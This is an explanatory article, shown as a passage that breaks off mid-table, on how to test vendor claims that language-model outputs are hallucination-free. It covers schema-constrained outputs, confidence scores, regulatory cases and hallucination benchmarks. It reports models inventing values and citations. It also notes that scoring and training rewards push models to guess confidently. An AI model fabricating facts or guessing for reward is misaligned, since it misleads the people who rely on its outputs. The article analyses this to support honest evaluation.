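# Testing claims that language model outputs are free of hallucination, including schema-constrained outputs and confidence scores

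## Hallucination, constrained decoding and confidence scores

A language model hallucinates when it presents as fact a statement that is false, or that is not supported by the source the user told it to use. Some companies that build products on these models say that their product never hallucinates, or rarely does. Others say that it always returns valid data, or that it gives each answer a score showing how far to trust it. These claims concern different properties, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

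The wording often makes claims about format hard to tell apart from claims about accurate content. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), which launched a feature that makes a model's output follow a format the developer specifies, reported "100% reliability" in the company's own tests. A post by the software vendor .txt on the blog of JSON Schema (2025), the project behind the usual language for specifying such formats, describes turning "a probabilistic model into a deterministic engine". Both phrases refer to the reliability of the format. OpenAI's announcement lists mistakes inside the data among the feature's limitations, but a reader who stops at the headline figure could easily miss this.

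### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program, fitted to a very large body of text, that continues whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are short strings of characters such as a common word, part of a rarer one, a bracket or a few digits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "DEEPSEEK", which a model may handle as D, EEP, SEE and K. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. It usually picks by sampling, which is a random draw weighted by those probabilities, but some set-ups always take the most probable token. A token probability describes how likely a piece of text is to follow the text before it, and nothing in the procedure itself compares a statement with the facts.

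Sampling also means that the same question can get different answers. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but Kalai was born in autumn. They argue that because birthdays follow no pattern, a model has no basis for inferring one that rarely or never appeared in its training text, so it produces a plausible-looking date instead. They estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

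### An invoice and three faulty outputs

Suppose a company uses a model to read invoices and pass the supplier, the date and the total to its accounting software. One invoice, from Northgate Paper, lists twelve boxes of paper at $45 each, a subtotal of $540, delivery at $20 and a total due of $560. The supplier forgot to date it.

Accounting software needs data in a fixed form, so the developer asks for JSON, a plain-text format that stores data as named fields with values. The developer also supplies a schema, a machine-readable description of the fields, types and permitted values that the output must have:

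```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "supplier": {"type": "string"},
   "date":     {"type": ["string", "null"]},
   "total":    {"type": "number"}},
 "required": ["supplier", "date", "total"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

All three fields must appear, and no others may. The supplier is a string, meaning a piece of text, and the total is a number. The date can be a string or `null`, which is JSON's way of marking a value as empty. For the Northgate invoice the correct output is:

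```
{"supplier": "Northgate Paper", "date": null, "total": 560}
```

Now take an output that breaks the schema:

```
{"supplier": "Northgate Paper", "date": null, "total": "560 dollars"}
```

The amount is right, but the output gives it as text where the schema requires a number, so the accounting software will probably reject it. Such faults are more a nuisance than a danger, because a program can detect them without looking at the invoice and can often repair them. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) reports that models often wrapped otherwise good JSON in explanatory text or stray backticks. The remedy was to keep only the text between the first opening brace and the last closing one.

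The next output fits the schema and has the wrong total:

```
{"supplier": "Northgate Paper", "date": null, "total": 540}
```

The model has returned the subtotal. *Information Extraction of Nested Complex Structure of Quantum Cascade Lasers* (2026) reports a similar error in extracting semiconductor laser designs, where layer widths of 3.8 and 13.0 came out as 0.38 and 1.3, probably because of a mix-up between nanometres and ångströms. Retrying does little to correct such errors. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, classifies invalid JSON and wrong answers in valid JSON separately, partly because retries help with invalid JSON but do not fix a wrong value.

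The last output also fits the schema, and it contains a date that the invoice does not:

```
{"supplier": "Northgate Paper", "date": "2026-03-14", "total": 560}
```

Some automatic checks test more than the format. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction* checks whether each extracted value occurs in the document's text and whether the amounts add up. On the Northgate invoice, the first check would catch the invented date. It would miss the wrong total, because 540 is printed on the page as the subtotal, but the arithmetic check would catch that error, because 540 plus 20 for delivery is not 540. An output that gave the customer's name as the supplier would pass both checks.

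Wrong values in well-formed outputs are common, though it is harder to say exactly how common. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each returned value with a reference answer. On the 5,000 records from ordinary prose, GPT-5.4 fitted the schema 99.97% of the time, but it got only 82.5% of the values exactly right and only 48.6% of the records entirely right. No model got more than 83.0% of values exactly right on prose, 67.2% on text scanned from documents, or 23.7% on meeting transcripts.

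These figures overstate the rate of real error. The scoring requires an exact match, so "United States" counts as wrong where the reference has "American", and a sample schema in the paper includes a free-text field for reasoning, which two correct outputs would rarely word the same way. The benchmark also comes from a vendor, JigsawStack, and newer models have appeared since. Individual cases are stronger evidence of error. In one meeting, the participants gave a product's target age as 15 to 35 years, and a model returned "25 to 35" in the right field and in an acceptable form.

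### The world, the source and "I don't know"

Whether a statement counts as an error depends on the source used to check it. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that receives a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who works on general question answering might call it correct.

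An error against the world is a false claim, whatever documents the model was given. An error against a supplied source is a claim that the source contradicts or does not contain, even if the claim is true. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls errors against world knowledge factuality hallucination and errors against the input faithfulness hallucination. Either error can occur without the other. If Northgate billed for twelve boxes and delivered ten, a model that returns 560 has read the invoice correctly, but the company does not owe $560. And 14 March may happen to be the day Northgate sent the invoice. The date would then be true, but the model could not have read it off the page, and a company that relies on such dates will eventually record a false one.

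Definitions differ on whether a claim is a hallucination when the source neither confirms nor contradicts it. Liu and colleagues propose classifying each claim as true, false or unknown, and counting only false claims as hallucinations. They report that work on summarization has counted any passage the source doesn't support, even a correct one. This difference matters less for data extraction, because a value in the date field amounts to a claim that the invoice bears that date. This invoice bears no date, so the claim is false under either definition.

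The choice of definition matters a good deal for published results because it shapes what a benchmark measures, as *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out. The technical labels are not much help because authors use them differently. Some use "extrinsic hallucination" for a claim that cannot be verified from the source, while Kalai and colleagues use it for one that contradicts the training data or external reality.

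An abstention is a response that gives no answer or indicates that the information is missing, such as "I don't know" or `null` in the date field. `null` is correct for the Northgate invoice, which has no printed date. If an invoice does have a date, `null` is an error, but a milder one than a made-up date, because a clerk can see the empty field and fill it in, while a plausible wrong date looks like a correct one.

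A low error rate, or even a claim of zero hallucination, means little unless the reader also knows how often the system declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues observe that one can easily build a system that never hallucinates by giving it a fixed list of questions with their answers, adding a calculator, and having it reply "I don't know" to everything else. Such a system would be useless for nearly every purpose.

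### Constrained decoding

A developer can put the schema in the prompt, check the output and try again if it does not fit. Constrained decoding instead enforces the schema while the model is generating the output. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to an output that fits the schema and sets the probability of all the others to zero (masking). In the invoice example, the total must be a number, so the software blocks a quotation mark at the start of the value, and the model cannot output "560 dollars". But the software checks only the schema, not the invoice, so it allows both 540 and 560. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all offer constrained decoding, according to *ExtractBench* (2026). In OpenAI's 2024 tests on complicated schemas, a model trained to follow them succeeded 93% of the time without constrained decoding and 100% with it. *Structured outputs*, Anthropic's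 documentation for its version, lists exceptions that include refusals and outputs cut off at the length limit.

The schema also affects whether the model can leave a value out. OpenAI's developer guide, *Structured Outputs*, requires every field to be present and suggests allowing `null` where a value may be missing. If the Northgate schema had allowed only a string for the date, the model would have had to enter some text, which could easily have been a made-up date. The guide also warns that a model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it, which can cause hallucinations.

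### Confidence scores

A confidence score is a number meant to be the probability that an output, or one field of it, is correct. Microsoft's *Interpret and improve accuracy and confidence scores*, written for a service that reads invoices and other documents, explains that a field with a score of 0.95 is likely correct 19 times out of 20. It suggests using the score to decide whether to accept a value automatically or flag it for a person to review. A missing value can also have a score, and `null` with a high score means the field is probably empty on the page too. In other systems, the language model writes the number itself. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) instructs the model to give an answer and the probability that it is correct. In the sample reply included in those instructions, the model judges the claim that the Sahara is the largest desert in the world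 to be false, with a confidence of 0.85.

Not all vendors intend their confidence scores as probabilities. Ragsdale, writing for the document-reading company LandingAI in *Introducing Confidence Scores*, states that a score of 0.80 does not mean an 80% chance of being correct, only that the system is less certain than at 0.95. The company still recommends 0.95 as a starting threshold, but it does not claim that at most one in twenty values above that threshold will be wrong. A customer who accepts all those values without review therefore cannot rely on that error rate.

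A confidence score is also different from a token probability. Date fields nearly always hold dates, so a model may give high probability to date-like text whether or not the invoice has a date on it. A schema does not define what the score means either. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a field called "confidence" only has to hold a number. Anthropic's schema-constrained output feature does not enforce minimum and maximum values during generation, so both 85 and 0.85 would fit the schema.

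### Three questions for an evaluator

Is the output well formed? A program can settle that with the output and the schema, and needs no invoice.

To check whether the output is true, a person or a program has to compare each value with the invoice, or with the world if that is what the vendor's claim is about.

To test whether a system's confidence scores indicate when it may be wrong, an evaluator needs many graded outputs with their scores, enough to check whether fields marked 0.95 are correct about 19 times in 20. This property is called calibration. A single output can't establish it, because if the wrong total of 540 has a score of 0.95, it may be the one error in twenty that such a score allows for.

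## Turning a reliability claim into a testable statement

An evaluator usually starts from a claim on a vendor's website, and the claim rarely makes clear what would count as evidence against it. In 2024 LexisNexis, which sells legal research software, published a post called "How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations". Lexis+ AI answers legal questions and links its citations to documents in the company's database. Further down the post, the company narrowed its promise to "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free", which covers the links but not the sentences around them.

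LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*, a review of archived marketing pages, traces what happened to the post. LexisNexis changed "Hallucination-Free" in the title to "Trustworthy" and removed the opening paragraph, which had repeated the promise. At least one lawyer had quoted that paragraph in a US case to explain relying on the tool, and was fined $3,500. The new wording is safer for the company, partly because nobody has said what would make a citation untrustworthy, so no test could refute the claim.

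Other legal vendors made similar promises. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought in August 2023, wrote that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts" because the company had limited it to answer from reliable sources "or not to answer at all". Thomson Reuters later spoke only of reducing hallucinations and urged users to verify everything. In February 2025, vLex contrasted its tool, Vincent AI, with "general-purpose AI tools prone to hallucination". Harvey was more careful. LLRX found little evidence that the company ever promised hallucination-free outputs. Harvey said that its August 2024 version had a lower hallucination rate, and it published a hallucination benchmark that October. A published rate is more useful to an evaluator than a promise, provided that the vendor also publishes how it counted hallucinations.

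### A disputed hallucination rate

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose software summarizes patients' records for hospital staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". Texas investigated and found this and the company's other accuracy figures "likely inaccurate", according to the Texas Attorney General's press release, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation* (2024). At least four major Texas hospitals had been sending patient data to the product.

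Pieces settled, and *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (Rangel, 2024) summarizes the terms, which run through 2029. The company must disclose its metrics clearly and must not make misleading or unsubstantiated statements about its products' accuracy or its measurement methods. Pieces denied wrongdoing and told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The state's press release does not include a competing rate, so an outsider can't tell how far off the investigators thought the figure was.

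It is also unclear whether the severe error rate Pieces claimed is per summary or per statement. The company had recently announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. For 5.4 million summaries, the claim allows at most 54 severe errors if the rate is per summary, or 1,080 if it is per statement and a typical summary makes 20 statements.

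Regulators have since acted against other claims about AI performance, though none of the cases below concerned a hallucination rate. Law360's *Unpacking Notable Details From FTC's AI Washing Cases* covers four cases that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, brought over security screening, web accessibility, facial recognition and the detection of AI-written text. In the text-detection case, Workado had advertised its detector as 98% accurate. Independent testing found it was 53% accurate on general-purpose content, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy* (2025). The FTC alleged that the underlying model's training had suited it only to academic writing. The FTC's final order bars Workado from claiming that such products work unless the company has "competent and reliable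 evidence" when it makes the claim.

The National Advertising Division, the US advertising industry's own watchdog, has also taken up the subject. In August 2026 it closed a case about a system that monitors care home residents, whose maker advertised that the system detects falls "with over 99% accuracy". Kilpatrick's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* notes that the watchdog opened the inquiry on its own initiative, as it often does with health and safety claims that consumers cannot easily check.

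### Five kinds of claim

Most reliability claims are of one of five kinds, which differ in what it takes to refute them.

| Kind of claim | Example | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Zero errors | CoCounsel "does not make up facts" | One confirmed error of the kind the vendor rules out |
| A rate below a bound | Fewer than 1 severe hallucination per 100,000 | More errors in a random sample than chance could plausibly produce at the claimed rate |
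| Better than a rival | Vincent AI hallucinates less than general-purpose tools | A named rival that does as well or better on the same inputs, with the same grading |
| Valid format | Every output fits the schema | One output that does not fit |
| Correct when confident | At least 95% of values scored 0.95 or higher are correct | More wrong values among those scores than chance could plausibly produce |

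A claim of zero hallucinations is the easiest to refute, but no sample can prove it, because a sample without errors shows only that errors are rare. A claimed nonzero rate can be consistent with an error or two, though a very low one may not be. Suppose an evaluator draws 1,000 Pieces summaries at random and finds one severe hallucination. If the true rate were the advertised 1 in 100,000 summaries, the chance of finding any would be about 1%, so that single error would be strong evidence against the claim. Finding none would be only weak evidence for it, because a system with a rate a hundred times higher, 1 in 1,000, would still produce a sample without errors 37% of the time. Supporting the advertised rate would take a far larger sample.

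The vLex comparison has a different weakness, which is that the company did not name the general-purpose tools it meant. If a general-purpose tool beat Vincent AI in a test, vLex could reply that it had meant others. A comparison also goes out of date when either side releases a new version.

A claim about format is easy to check, but readers can mistake it for a claim that the contents are correct. The invoice output with the wrong total of 540 does not refute it, because that output fits the schema. The vendor has to specify whether refusals and outputs cut off at the length limit count as failures. For a claim about confident outputs, the vendor has to state both the confidence threshold and the error rate for outputs above it.

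### What a testable claim must specify

The claim should first specify whether errors are counted per answer, statement, field or whole record. Suppose the invoice system processes 1,000 invoices with three fields each and gets 30 fields wrong, an error rate of 1% of fields. If each wrong field is in a different invoice, 3% of invoices contain an error, and the company has 30 faulty entries in its accounts.

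The definition of an error can change a result even more. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), which tests ways of making models abstain, counts a hallucination whenever a model answers a question it should have abstained from. A wrong answer to an answerable question lowers the accuracy score but is not a hallucination by this measure. In one of the paper's tests, which supplies no source material, every answer counts as a hallucination, even a true one. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer that fails an exact-match test is not necessarily a hallucination.

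Before the test, the vendor should also write a rule for which errors count as severe. In a patient summary, a wrong drug dose is clearly worse than a misspelled street name, but many errors fall in between. If the vendor's staff decide what counts as severe after seeing the errors, they can lower the rate of severe errors without improving the product. Publishing the overall error rate as well makes this easier to notice.

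The Workado case shows why the inputs matter. A detector that works on academic papers may fail on blog posts, so a customer needs the error rate on the kind of text they will submit. Similarly, a legal tool that its vendor tested on well-known cases may fail when a lawyer uses it for obscure ones.

Abstentions affect both how many errors a system makes and how its vendor can report them. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-8B with a reward of one for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty, and zero for a wrong answer. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained model abstained 55.2% of the time. When it did answer, it was right 40.2% of the time, up from 22.3% before the training. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 27% of all the questions, but 59.8% of the answers it gave were wrong. Both figures are accurate, and a vendor would probably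 prefer to advertise the lower one. A reader who also knows the coverage (the share of questions answered, here 44.8%) can calculate either figure from the other.

Finally, a claim needs a system version and a date, because vendors often replace the underlying models, and old test results, good or bad, then go out of date. LLRX criticizes people who in 2026 still cite a Stanford team's 2024 audit of legal research tools as evidence against the vendors, because the tools have improved a great deal since then.

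### A vendor claim rewritten

The LexisNexis promise that "all linked legal citations are hallucination-free" could become testable in this form:

> Every linked citation in Lexis+ AI's answers to research questions that US customers sent in April 2024 leads to a real document that matches the name and reference shown. The unit is one linked citation, and even a minor mismatch counts as an error. The claim covers the version in service that month. LexisNexis also reports the share of questions that received no answer or an answer without linked citations.

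The month and the group of customers are only examples, but with terms like these an evaluator could sample questions, follow the links and count. A program could do most of this.

A system could pass this test and still mislead its users. Suppose an answer says "A tenant may stop paying rent as soon as a repair is late" and links to a real case. The court in that case let a tenant withhold rent, but only because the home was unfit to live in and the landlord had ignored written notice. The citation is correct under the rewritten claim because the link works and the name matches, even though the sentence is wrong and the case does not support it.

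A second claim, that each cited document supports the sentence citing it, would cover this kind of error. This claim is much harder to test, because someone with legal training has to read the document, and two lawyers may disagree about whether it supports the sentence. The original wording did not specify which claim LexisNexis was making, and a lawyer would want both to be true.

### Whether zero is possible

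Some researchers argue that language models will inevitably hallucinate. If they are right, a claim of zero errors can be rejected without testing. Kalai and colleagues prove a limited version of the inevitability argument for base models, which have completed only the first stage of training, learning to imitate a large body of text. They reject the argument for language models in general.

Their proof links producing errors to recognizing them. Take a collection of statements in which half are valid ones from the training text and half are plausible errors picked at random. The task is to sort them. A language model can serve as the sorter without further training: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain cut-off, and an error otherwise. A model that seldom produces errors must give them little probability, so it should also sort well. It follows that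 a model that sorts badly will produce errors. In its simplest form the result is:

```
error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ
```

Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of plausible errors. For a question about a birthday, the ratio is tiny because 364 dates are wrong and only the right date and "I don't know" are valid. The factor of 2 reflects the half-and-half mixture. Where the training text doesn't help, sorting has an error rate of one half, and the bound on the model's own error rate approaches 100%.

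The last term, δ, is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the frequency of those statements in the training text. The first stage of training pushes δ toward zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better by simply rescaling its probabilities.

The estimate for birthdays that appear only once in the training text comes from a related theorem, which builds on Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If 20% of the birthday statements in a text concern people whose birthdays appear just once, roughly 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would concern people whose birthdays the text never gave, so the model could not have learned them from it.

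The exact bound subtracts some corrections. With N training statements and 364 wrong dates per person, the error rate is, with at least 99% probability, no lower than:

```
0.20 − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ
```

If δ is zero, this comes to 18.9% when N is a billion statements and 7.7% when N is a million. So 20% is a good approximation only for very large collections of facts. The theorem also concerns facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, and gives no error rate for a system that reads a date off an invoice.

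The bound also allows for a model that makes no errors, as long as its δ is large, which means that it no longer imitates its training text closely. Later stages of training can increase δ. The system that Kalai and colleagues describe, which has a fixed list of answers and responds "I don't know" to everything else, is an extreme case.

### Why tests reward guessing

Even if models can learn to abstain, they still guess often, and Kalai and colleagues put much of the blame on how developers score them. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined marked answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument to training,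 where rewards that favor long and confident answers over accurate ones can teach a model to invent details.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated threshold t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. An abstention still scores zero. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that has probability p of being right can then expect this score from answering:

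```
p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3
```

The result is zero at p = 0.75, positive above it and negative below it, so answering pays only when the model is more than 75% likely to be right. (The paper gives the penalty for this threshold as 2, which is a slip, because a penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile from about 67%.)

If a model has a 60% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, its expected score under ordinary marking is 60 points if it answers them all and zero if it abstains. With the penalty, answering them all would on average earn 60 points and lose 120, for a total of −60, so abstaining scores higher. The scheme only works if the model can distinguish questions it has a 60% chance of getting right from those where the chance is 90%.

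### Zero errors and coverage

Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain. They also expect that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are impossible to answer. These positions are compatible because an abstention is neither a correct answer nor a hallucination. Much of the dispute over inevitability therefore depends on whether the system has to answer. Kalai and colleagues also cite theoretical work showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training text must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

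Abstaining when uncertain does not catch every error. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* notes that wrong answers are not always guesses, and that models can confidently repeat common human misconceptions. Having the system search a database first, as the legal vendors do, does not help enough either. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong grading still rewards guessing when the search finds nothing useful, and that search may not prevent a model from contradicting the text it was given.

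Later experiments suggest that abstention can remove many errors with a moderate loss of performance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewarded models for answering "I don't know" during training. Moderate rewards cut wrong answers significantly without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* reports that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with only an added instruction to abstain, had no hallucinations on 50 test questions, but they also declined 10% of the questions they should have answered. These are old models, and 50 questions are far too few to support a general claim of zero hallucinations.

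Casetext's description of CoCounsel allowed for this trade-off in its closing words, "or not to answer at all", but gave no coverage figure. Suppose Casetext had claimed that CoCounsel answers at least 80% of customers' research questions and makes up no facts in those answers. An evaluator could then refute the claim by finding one made-up fact, or by showing that the tool declines to answer much more than 20% of the questions.

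## What benchmark scores can and cannot show

Vendors often support a reliability claim with a score from a public benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the results. Evaluators usually look at these scores first because they are free and cover most well-known models. The scores are easy to misread, because several benchmarks report a hallucination rate or a factuality score but use different tasks and divide by different totals.

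### Recalling facts without sources

In the simplest design, the model answers short factual questions without documents or tools. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe such a test from their company, Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models. A software agent writes questions from authoritative publications in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and rewrites or drops the ambiguous ones. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

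The current version, v1.1, has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Another language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compares each answer with a reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect, while a reply that the model is not certain counts as not attempted. Artificial Analysis turns the grades into three figures:

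```
accuracy           = correct / all questions
hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)
net score          = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions
```

The net score subtracts as much for a wrong answer as it adds for a right one, so a guess raises the expected score only if it is more than 50% likely to be right.

SimpleQA Verified works in much the same way. Google researchers published it in 2025 as a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, an older OpenAI test, and a language model again grades the answers. The main score, F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. A model that gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 20 wrong and declines 20 has shares of 60% and 75%, for an F1 of 67%. A guess raises F1 whenever its chance of being right is more than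 half the current F1, or about 33% in this example. SimpleQA Verified therefore discourages guessing less than AA-Omniscience's net score does. When the test launched, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had an F1 of 55.6%, but that model is now several generations old.

### What the hallucination rate divides by

AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, not among all questions.

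In early November 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 68%, and a net score of 46. The difference of 22 points is the share of all questions it got wrong. Of 1,000 questions, then, it would get 680 right and 220 wrong and decline about 100, leaving partial answers aside:

```
220 / (220 + 100) = 69%   hallucination rate
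220 / 1,000       = 22%   of all questions
220 / (680 + 220) = 24%   of the questions it answered
```

Anyone who reads the first figure as "wrong 69% of the time" overstates the error rate about threefold.

Journalists do misread the hallucination rate, which is a percentage of the questions a model did not answer correctly. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon "hallucinates 4.2% of the time", the lowest rate of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. For a model that answered 45% correctly, that rate would mean hallucinating on 4.2% of the remaining 55%, or 2.3% of all questions. The article also seems to name the wrong model, since Artificial Analysis' leaderboard lists a rate of 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Carbon.

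*Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. It reports 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate for one model, but under that definition correct and wrong answers would add up to 142%. The rate is actually the share of wrong answers among the questions the model did not answer correctly. The model was therefore wrong on 88% of the remaining 46%, or about 40% of all questions.

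The leaderboard's rounded figures are enough to work out the more useful rates for all three models, again ignoring partial answers. Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score of 54. Argon's net score is not among the three highest, so its accuracy can't be above about 49%. The lower limit of 45% comes from Voss.

| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of questions answered |
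|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | about 69% | 22% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59% | 11% | about 5% | about 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 45–49% | 4% | about 2% | 4–5% |

Argon has the lowest rate in every column, but it leaves about half the questions without a full answer. Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, but with the three-point penalty for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues propose for a 75% confidence threshold, it would score 2 (68 − 3 × 22), compared with about 45 for Carbon. This comparison is rough because the models might have declined more often if they had been told about the penalty.

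A change in the hallucination rate can also be misleading. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that, on the previous version of the test, the rate rose from 63.6% for Claude Fable 5 to 72.6% for Fable 5.1, while accuracy rose from 65.4% to 67.2%. The share of all questions answered wrongly rose from 22.0% to 23.8%. The nine-point increase in the hallucination rate therefore reflects fewer than two extra wrong answers per hundred questions, which the extra correct answers offset in the net score.

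Figures in the same post can be used to check the definition. Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions, so its rate would be 80%, not 72.6%, if it counted every attempt that was not fully correct. The difference corresponds to partial answers on about 2.4% of the questions, which the formula does not count as hallucinations.

A model can get a low hallucination rate without knowing anything, by declining to answer. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, ranks first on an older version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, with a rate of 1%. It probably declined nearly every question it could not answer, which for a model of that size would be most of the test. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in the net score. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they first tested.

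### Keeping to a supplied document

Other benchmarks test whether a model's output stays faithful to a document it is given, which is closer to the invoice system's task. Vectara, a company that sells document search software, asks models to summarize more than 7,700 articles using only the information in each article. Its own detection program, the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model, compares each summary with the article. Vectara publishes each model's hallucination rate, which is the share of its summaries that the program classifies as unsupported, along with the share of articles for which the model produced a summary.

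Intelligibberish's *The Hallucination Showdown* (2026), a comparison of chatbots, lists Vectara's March 2026 hallucination rates as 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A difference that small could easily be due to chance. The rate is also the share of summaries that contain an error, so if a typical summary makes ten statements and a bad one contains a single error, only about 1% of statements are wrong.

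Intelligibberish objects that people seldom ask a chatbot to summarize a document they already have, and more often ask questions they cannot answer themselves. This objection is fair for chatbots, but it does not apply to a company that feeds documents to a model all day.

FACTS Grounding, from Google DeepMind, has more varied tasks. The version launched in 2024 had 1,719 examples, each with a document of up to about 32,000 tokens, a request such as a question or a summary, and an instruction to rely only on the document. Language models from three companies grade each response in two steps. They first reject responses that don't properly address the request, so that a model can't score well by saying almost nothing. They then check whether the document supports everything in the response, and the benchmark averages their verdicts.

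In late 2025, Google included an updated version of its grounding benchmark in a larger set of factuality tests. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives grounding scores of 69.6% for GPT-5, 69.0% for Gemini 3 Pro and 62.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. Subtracting these scores from 100 does not give a hallucination rate, because a response can also fail by being unhelpful.

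### Long conversations with citations

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tests a harder task, writing long answers that cite their sources. The benchmark has 950 opening questions, 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After the model answers, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, one after the other, so each conversation has three answers.

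For all topics except programming, the grading goes claim by claim. A program picks out claims that come with a citation, searches the web for the cited source and, where it can, retrieves the full text, including PDF files. GPT-5-mini then decides whether the source exists as cited and whether it supports the claim. Failing either check makes the claim a hallucination:

```
hallucination rate = hallucinated claims / claims that could be checked
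```

To limit costs, Fan and colleagues used 100 questions per topic and five claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims. For programming, they graded 600 whole answers and counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any invented package, import or function call.

They ran two models both with and without web search. The figures are hallucination rates in percent:

| Model | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
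|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), no search | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 (reasoning), search | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, no search | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average hallucination rate for Opus 4.5 and helped GPT-5.2 less. But with search, GPT-5.2 did slightly worse on legal cases and Opus 4.5 did slightly worse on programming. The averages mix two units, since three columns are shares of claims and the programming column is a share of answers.

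Search mostly eliminated invented sources, but many claims still cited sources that did not support them. On research questions, the share of Opus 4.5's claims with a faulty reference fell from 38.6% to 7.0% with search. The share whose source did not support the claim fell from 83.9% to 29.5%, and for GPT-5.2 with search it was still 51.6%. Fan and colleagues attribute some of these unsupported claims to papers that exist mainly as PDF files, which the models could not open from the links they found. The tenancy answer had the same problem, since its link led to a real case that did not support it.

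A true claim with the wrong citation counts as a hallucination, so these rates do not mean that 30% or 60% of the claims were false. A model without search also has to cite from memory, which is difficult for a paper with fewer than 30 citations. The rates are good evidence about whether a reader can trust a citation, but weaker evidence about whether the claim itself is true.

### The same models on different tests

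Three models that were current at the end of 2025 appear in both the FACTS tests and HalluHard, and they rank differently:

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
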